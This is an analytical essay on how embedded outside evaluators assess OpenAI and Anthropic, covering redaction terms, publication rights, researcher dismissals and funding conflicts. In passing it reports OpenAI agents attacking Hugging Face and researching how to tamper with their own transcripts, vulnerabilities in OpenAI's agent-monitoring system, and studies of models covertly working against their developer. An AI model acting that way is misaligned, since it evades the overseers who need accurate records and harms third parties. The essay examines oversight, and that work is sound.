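METR could dispute Anthropic's account of its own acceleration because it had spent weeks with the company's internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The same conflict is likely to recur in embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. These evaluators learn much more than people who test a public model and can publish nearly everything they find, but most of what embedded evaluators learn is confidential.

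Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the company anyway. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. An outsider can't see any of this, and a company has good security reasons not to publish a full description of its monitors.

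Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fears have some basis, because the leading evaluators work with several competing developers. But a person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

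### The report on the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood Research worked under terms of this kind when they investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. According to METR's report, OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. That included almost everything they learned on site, trade secret or not.

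The researchers and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each gap. According to the redaction statement at the top of the report, they agreed on how to describe everything important that OpenAI removed. The statement is more useful than a general assurance because readers can see many of the gaps for themselves. For example, one footnote explains that OpenAI removed some figures about the length of the agents' transcripts to protect its intellectual property.

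The cuts to the agents' reasoning matter more. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 extracts from the raw chain of thought, but OpenAI limited the public report to thirty. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets and marked where they were unsure what the original meant. This is a sensible compromise, but a reader who wants to judge an agent's motives has to rely on the investigators' reading of the paraphrased passages.

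OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change the tone of its earlier reports on the company's models. OpenAI had no stated right to demand such edits, and the investigators stood by their conclusions. They acknowledged, though, that they had not wanted to deter companies from inviting outsiders in. Readers still can't compare the published tone with the original, and a redaction statement doesn't cover such changes.

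Publishing the limits of their evidence may have helped the investigators get more of it. They noted in their second report to OpenAI that their set of transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a more comprehensive set. OpenAI may simply have wanted an accurate report, but it also had reason to prefer sharing more transcripts to having a public caveat that some were missing.

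### The September promises

In September, the heads of both companies made promises that sounded much broader. Amodei wanted outsiders to be free to report their most important results "without editorial control". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised them "employee-like access".

Neither phrase about editing rules out redaction. Amodei's own proposal included a list of information that developers could remove, and OpenAI said companies should be able to protect sensitive information. The promises also did not specify who would decide whether a fact was confidential if the company and the evaluator disagreed.

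OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments later that month. They give the company time to fix problems before the evaluator publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give companies this time, and it protects the public as long as it is limited. Under the principles, the two sides would also agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest.

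Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims. The developer states a claim, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it, and the result appears in a public report. If the claims are public before the work begins, anyone can check afterwards whether the report gives a verdict on each one, which Apollo's other safeguards don't allow.

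### What the companies sought in October

Despite the promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

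Both companies disputed at least part of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This would be an improvement on METR's earlier contracts, under which OpenAI had to approve the text. But it is still unclear from this reply how much control OpenAI had sought, since a company that can redact any non-public fact may have little need for an approval right.

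Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it said, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship.

This distinction has some merit, because a new evaluator is more likely to misread a result or reveal a secret without realising it. However, comments and redactions would deal with both problems. The rule also gives Anthropic the most control over evaluators with no record of publishing unwelcome findings about it. Readers already have less reason to trust a first report from such a firm, and Anthropic's right to approve the report gives them even less.

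METR's experience fits this account. Anthropic could veto METR's October review. According to METR, it could only redact the November one, though the two exercises also differed in other ways.

Much less is public about Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. In September, the company chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, but said the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Anthropic did not say in its reply whether Faculty counts as a new evaluator. If it does, Anthropic might have to approve Faculty's reports, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

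### The monitoring pilot: 61 pages and a summary

METR and Redwood Research published an account of another exercise at OpenAI on 22 October. From 21 July to 11 August, each had sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff. CNA reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

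OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

A short public version was reasonable because a full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help someone defeat it. The summary came out about ten weeks after the work ended, and by then OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood were able to add that they had not verified the fixes, which let readers distinguish what the researchers had found from what OpenAI had told them later.

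The rule against disclosing redactions is much harder to defend. If evaluators said that OpenAI had removed something important, an attacker still wouldn't learn what it was. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether the summary is brief because the subject is sensitive or because OpenAI wanted to leave out an awkward finding. METR and Redwood may have had no objection to the cuts, but under these terms they couldn't independently tell readers that either.

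The pilot overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, so OpenAI had two sets of terms with the same two organisations at once, and only one of them let researchers report whether the company had removed anything important. By the time the pilot's summary came out, OpenAI had told Reuters that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The pilot probably predates that practice, but the difference makes it risky to infer an evaluator's rights from the developer's general statements.

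### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work and its rules. Assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The announced terms differ a good deal between organisations.

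| Assessor | Subject | What it may publish | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations | Redaction of confidential information; a special rule for what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings | Redaction of confidential information |
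| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report over which it has editorial control | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons and findings as the work goes on | Redaction of confidential information; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent reviewer's. OpenAI will use Goodfire's findings to improve its own models, and the newsletter thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but the resulting publications are not an independent assessment of OpenAI.

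METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, so a reinforcement learning run is a suitable place to look for incentives to cheat. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope. That assessment would show whether METR gets the greater transparency it expected after the pilot.

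Apollo and Transluce have explained their rights in more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. Each of its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess.

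OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a similar rule for access. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, technical feasibility or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it might look bad.

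Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, sets out the terms for a six-week pilot beginning in early December. OpenAI will see the report in advance and can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information", which is a very broad category. The announcement has no sentence like Apollo's barring redactions made because a finding is unfavourable, but Transluce may disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

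In both cases, OpenAI "requests" redactions, whereas it could make them itself in the Hugging Face report. The new wording may mean that an assessor can refuse, but the agreements also have a process for disputes, and the practical effect will depend on who wins them.

### Who decides a dispute over a redaction

OpenAI described that process in its November post, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. A disagreement first goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and executives, who have a set period to resolve it. If they can't, it goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI must tell the committee promptly whenever a dispute reaches the executives. Transluce confirms that the process covers redactions and says it can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

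This is one of the more important improvements in the agreements, because under the earlier contracts nobody outside OpenAI's management had an announced role in deciding whether a fact was really confidential. The committee will also receive the unredacted reports, and its members can speak privately with the assessors during the work, so management can't keep a serious finding from the board by redacting it.

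The committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, although OpenAI describes it as independent, and its members have duties beyond informing the public. They might read an alarming passage, make OpenAI fix the problem and still agree that the passage should stay confidential. That could be the right decision, but the public would see only the redacted report and whatever the assessor could tell them about the redactions.

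### Apollo's rule on attestation

Apollo also can't publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a reward used in training had encouraged a model to hide its mistakes. This would bear directly on the first claim Apollo is testing, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control. Apollo couldn't publish the engineer's remark, but it could look for evidence in the training data and records it can access. If it found enough, it could publish the finding, subject to redactions. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the fact.

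The rule prevents a casual remark from becoming a public accusation without a check, which matters because employees can misremember or repeat a rumour about another team's work. Staff may also talk more freely if they know that Apollo won't publish what they say on their word alone. An attestation is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, because OpenAI makes the statement in its own name and could face consequences if it is false.

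But OpenAI has much influence over both ways of publishing. It grants the access Apollo would need to establish a fact independently, and that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. If Apollo asks for an attestation instead, OpenAI drafts or approves the wording. The wording can matter a lot, as it did when OpenAI's assurances to METR covered only "direct" training pressure.

A refusal would also be hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, because nobody could confirm the claim, or because it was true and embarrassing. Apollo can explain how the refusal affects its conclusions but may not be able to reveal what the engineer said. The right to report a refusal is still valuable. METR's table of assurances listed what OpenAI had been willing to state about GPT-5, but readers of such a table can't tell whether the company declined to state anything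 else.

OpenAI also decides which employees may speak to assessors. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee would therefore find it difficult to raise a concern privately through this pilot. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and have a process for getting statements about things they learned informally.

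### Models that stay inside the company

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may affect Transluce's report more than any other restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, including its raw chain of thought, but its public report will draw only on assessments of released models. The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings.

This hides from the public much of what makes an embedded assessment worth doing. If OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on the released models but missed obvious deception by the internal one, Transluce could report the good results in full. It might be able to add that a restriction had affected its conclusions, but readers would struggle to guess why.

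OpenAI has some reason to want the ban. Details of an unreleased model could reveal the company's plans to competitors, and results from an unfinished version might not apply to the final product. Six weeks is also a short time to decide what can safely be said about a model the public has never heard of.

However, OpenAI allowed more in August. The report on the Hugging Face attack discussed agents running on an unreleased model, which the investigators identified only by a label. OpenAI redacted particular details that concerned it. Apollo will also examine unreleased models, and the terms that thezvi quotes contain no similar ban. So OpenAI could probably have protected its secrets without ruling out a whole category of findings.

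### The criticism and OpenAI's case

Much of the criticism in November was about access rather than editing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the four assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read staff discussions on OpenAI's internal Slack. She told Boise State Public Radio that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

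Former OpenAI researchers made a similar complaint. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, said embedded auditing would work only if auditors "really get employee-level access", and accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni recalled, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they needed to, given that Altman had already made a public commitment. Both men were among three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, but Transluce itself supports their main point, stating that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

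Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor, and in many cases approves the assessor's team members and chooses which OpenAI staff they can speak to. Transluce explains that OpenAI can screen Transluce's people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are ordinary grounds, but OpenAI could interpret "confidentiality" broadly enough to exclude someone with a record of publishing unwelcome findings.

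A redaction statement is also less informative when the assessment's scope is narrow, because it can't cover what the assessor never saw. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the METR assessment is narrower than METR had proposed, and thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Transluce has the best published answer to this problem. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions, so readers will know about any refusal. Apollo's commitment to list the questions it couldn't assess serves a similar purpose.

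OpenAI's case for its terms is stronger than some of the criticism suggests. No standard for embedded assessments existed, and the company developed its rules with input from the assessors. It is letting outsiders see source code, training data and monitoring records that competitors would want. Where direct access would expose its most sensitive secrets, such as model weights, it will consider alternatives, including having its own researchers run analyses alongside the assessors. OpenAI says it makes assessors work on site and on its devices mainly to protect what they see. A leak in the first month could easily end embedded assessments at OpenAI, and perhaps elsewhere, so there is a case for starting with limited access and expanding it.

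OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also wants a range of approaches, from long on-site investigations to reviews of public documents. Different terms for different assessors could then be useful, because a brief review of alignment tests doesn't need the same access as a search for misbehaviour in a training run.

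This is a good argument for a cautious first phase, but that phase still isn't what Altman promised in September. The argument also explains the limits on access better than it explains the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, since OpenAI will already have let Transluce see those models. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results influence release decisions. They haven't finalised the details, so they could still replace the ban with case-by-case redactions.

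## How does dependence on access and money affect what evaluators say?

Transluce's follow-up at OpenAI will go ahead only if the two sides agree on the details. An evaluator that wants a second engagement has a reason to stay on good terms with the company during the first, even if its contract gives it complete control over the text. The developer usually decides whom to invite, how long they stay and what they can see, and in some cases it also pays them. These decisions can affect a report before anyone drafts it, and their influence wouldn't show up in a redaction statement.

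### Choosing the evaluator

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts see as a threat to evaluators' independence. A company can benefit from this choice without pressuring anyone. Suppose two of five competent evaluators would honestly find some ambiguous evidence less worrying than the other three would. If the company invites only those two, both can write exactly what they think, and the public will still get a more reassuring picture than all five would have given.

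Evaluators who also need the work have a reason to become more lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the present market with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors then relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages.

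There is little sign that AI developers have shopped around like this. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with METR again after it published findings that embarrassed them, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four assessors OpenAI chose in November credible but criticises their access. But developers currently have few well-known evaluators to choose from. As more evaluators enter the market, a developer will find it easier to pick a sympathetic one without anybody noticing.

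An evaluator may also hope for better terms next time. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier, which adds access like an employee's.

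SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio is therefore judging the work of the company that will decide whether to move it up a tier.

Anthropic restricts new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other, but SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by announcing its criteria for the promotion in advance, such as secure handling of information, and by committing not to refuse it because of the review's conclusions.

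### Two days that became six

An evaluator's report can depend heavily on how much time the company allows. For the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI at first invited the METR and Redwood researchers for two days and let them investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. It later invited them back twice, for two days each time.

The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. METR's investigators report that they had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a phase of a project, until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to one agent, which organised much of the others' work and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Without that visit, the investigators might have published an account that mistook one of the main organisers for a project phase.

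The three investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, far more text than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details, according to Mother Jones. With more time, people could have checked more of that output.

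OpenAI deserves credit for extending the work, and the investigators thanked it for doing so. But they had no announced right to the extra days. An evaluator that may need to ask a company for more time has a reason to avoid disputes with it during the first visit.

### What the investigators wrote about deterrence

METR and Redwood wrote in a footnote to the same report that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their claims and conclusions.

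This is the most direct public evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. The investigators were partly concerned that the public would learn less about the next incident if companies stopped inviting outsiders. They didn't report a threat from OpenAI, and they weren't protecting their income, since METR took no fee. An evaluator that cares a great deal about safety may feel more pressure to keep its access than one that only wants the money.

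The footnote doesn't identify the judgement calls. They could have been small, such as choosing a neutral word over an angry one or accepting a redaction that wasn't worth disputing. The published report still described about 700 agents attacking another company and many agents researching how to tamper with their own transcripts. The pressure evidently didn't keep the main findings out of it, but may have affected their emphasis and tone.

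Evaluators have some power too. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI needed credible outside evaluators, and few were available. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), but journalists would notice if either company dropped it after a critical report. A small, little-known firm lacks that protection and probably wouldn't risk publishing a footnote like METR's.

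### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on the company's employees, who can tell them where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni says he had also helped investigate the attack.

Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI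 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". By contrast, OpenAI told Wang she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access and opened a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI says that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Its research leaders said the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

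The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what led up to the dismissals. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. Balesni says the security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside OpenAI. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

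OpenAI's public statements don't identify the information that the three are accused of mishandling, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to investigate a leak about the design of its models, and privacy can limit what it says about former staff. But Balesni and Korbak had argued for more openness towards outsiders, and an accusation as vague as "the way I communicated" is hard to answer.

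The dismissals can affect evaluators' reports whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be understandable. An employee who has seen the company search colleagues' phones for messages to an evaluator may well decide to answer only the question asked. Even if OpenAI redacted nothing, the evaluator could then write a reassuring report in good faith because nobody mentioned a failed test or a missing log.

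The evaluators also lost an ally inside OpenAI. According to the Journal, colleagues had disagreed about how much METR should see of the Hugging Face incident. The head of research and safety wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. That was prudent if it didn't know the facts, but METR was also hoping for more work at OpenAI at the time, which gave it another reason to stay quiet.

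The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. It didn't, and in November it signed METR as one of four assessors. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Such rules would help OpenAI as well as its staff. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, so they can at least know in advance which subjects are safe to discuss.

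### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators differ a good deal in how much they depend on developers for money.

| Evaluator | What it receives from developers | Other reasons to keep the developer happy |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No fee, but free access and use of models | It needs permission to see internal systems |
| SecureBio | Testing costs from some companies, nothing from others | Anthropic will decide whether to widen its access and publication rights |
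| Faculty | Direct funding from Anthropic for its embedded work | Its parent, Accenture, sells services built on Claude |

METR has the least reason to worry about losing a fee. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. During the Hugging Face investigation, its team used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, equal to about 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024. The credits paid for experiments rather than salaries, so METR could survive without them, but it might not have been able to analyse the transcripts without them.

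Refusing payment doesn't guarantee an evaluator control over the text. Under an unpaid agreement, METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Other organisations need income from developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the question is whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

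### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Accenture has more at stake than an evaluation fee. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

Anthropic and Accenture were already close commercial partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, the tool's largest deployment so far. The companies also planned to sell products together to banks, hospitals and governments. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, the finding could therefore hurt Accenture's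 sales as well as Anthropic's.

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture would fail. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a looser standard, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a huge firm with many other clients, so it could argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic and could afford to lose the contract more easily than a small evaluator could. But a firm can have a strong interest in a client's success even if it could survive without that client.

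The closest precedent is probably Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. Given that precedent, readers might reasonably discount a favourable report on Claude from Faculty, even if every word is accurate, though the Enron case doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient.

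Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses and governments use AI in practice, which is a sensible reason. It also said openly that it would fund the work directly because the matter was urgent, and that money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Stanciuc (2026) made the direct funding her headline, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. However, pooled money would replace only the evaluation fee, and Accenture would still be selling Claude.

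### Evidence from drug trials and pollution audits

There is little systematic evidence on how sponsors influence reports in frontier AI evaluation because the field is so new, but researchers in older fields have studied sponsors' contracts and payments.

*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared the protocols of 44 drug-industry trials with the articles that followed. A protocol is the plan that researchers submit to an ethics committee before a trial starts, and a committee in Copenhagen had approved these in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols limited the investigators' right to publish. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles mentioned these limits.

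The study is a good reason not to assume that evaluators were free to publish when a system card doesn't mention publication terms. Doctors reading those articles had no sign that a sponsor could have blocked publication. METR already discloses much more in its notes on its contracts. The researchers could make the comparison only because an ethics committee had kept the protocols. No comparable archive of evaluators' contracts is open to researchers, so nobody can work out what share of the findings in system cards were subject to a developer's approval.

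The study didn't measure whether sponsors used their rights or whether the articles' conclusions would otherwise have been different, so we can't use it to estimate how often developers suppress findings about AI. The sponsors had also initiated the trials, so the trials are more like tests that a developer commissions than like METR's work, where the evaluator designs the tests.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of selection and payment directly, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to get a yearly pollution audit from a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. For two years, the researchers ran an experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers:

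- assigned the auditors at random;
- paid them a fixed fee from a central pool;
- sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

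This is strong evidence that an auditor can mislead the public even if the client never edits the report. The plants' power to choose and pay their auditors was apparently enough to distort the reports. But the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled funding, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A pooled fund for AI evaluators that copied only the payment arrangement might achieve much less.

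The Gujarat numbers don't transfer to AI either. Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms competing for routine work, whereas METR takes no fee and depends heavily on its reputation. Pollution readings also had a right answer, so a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instrument and find out whether the first had lied. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so much depending on how METR treated cheating that nobody could have said which one deserved an accuracy bonus. Repeat tests would still catch invented results and simple mistakes if a second evaluator could get access to the same checkpoint.

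### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million a year for each leading company. Two contributions at the upper end would exceed the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026.

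Under the plan, an independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, although its members are the companies to be assessed. This is practical because the Forum already has a smaller safety fund, but companies could stop paying into a voluntary fund. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Board's first six years, so it couldn't take that money back after an unwelcome decision, but the Board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

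Kalkar and colleagues would make paying into the fund a legal duty and bar both companies and evaluators from managing it. Evaluators would submit a plan before starting work and be paid in stages if they followed it or justified any changes. They would get no extra pay for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the money would go into a reserve for replication and retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The reserve would serve a similar purpose to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

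A fund like this would help evaluators that depend on fees. It would not have changed METR's footnote, because METR had taken no money from OpenAI. The investigators were concerned about future invitations, and a company that pays into a fund can still refuse to give evaluators access.

### Assignment by a third party

If an outside body assigned evaluators, companies couldn't pick the ones most likely to favour them. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving this job to a committee under the fund, which would match each assessment to an evaluator's expertise and rotate the work among qualified evaluators. A company could still object to an assignment because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

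Having a regulator choose the evaluator would make direct payment less of a problem. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm it regulates to undergo a review by a "skilled person" and can appoint the reviewer itself. The firm pays, but if the regulator has chosen the reviewer, the reviewer can write a harsh report without losing the goodwill of whoever hires it.

Assigning evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would be harder for frontier AI. Only a few organisations can investigate a training run, and some of them specialise in different risks. The committee assigning evaluators might have only one or two suitable candidates, and a company would have reasonable security concerns about admitting a team it had never vetted. The committee could also develop its own preferences, which would give evaluators a reason to please it. Still, a company could no longer drop an evaluator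 because of its last report, provided that the committee's decision also guaranteed the evaluator enough time and access to do the work.

### Standing access

With standing access, an evaluator would not need a new invitation for each model and would lose access only if it broke agreed rules, such as those on confidentiality. One informal proposal would give an evaluator a login to any model that at least ten people at the developer can use. The evaluator could then write a critical report without risking its next assessment, and could start work long before a launch.

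Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to this so far. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic says it can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. But if Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, METR will still have to consider how each report affects the relationship. The contract would have to limit the grounds for ending access, and preferably let METR publish Anthropic's reason for ending it.

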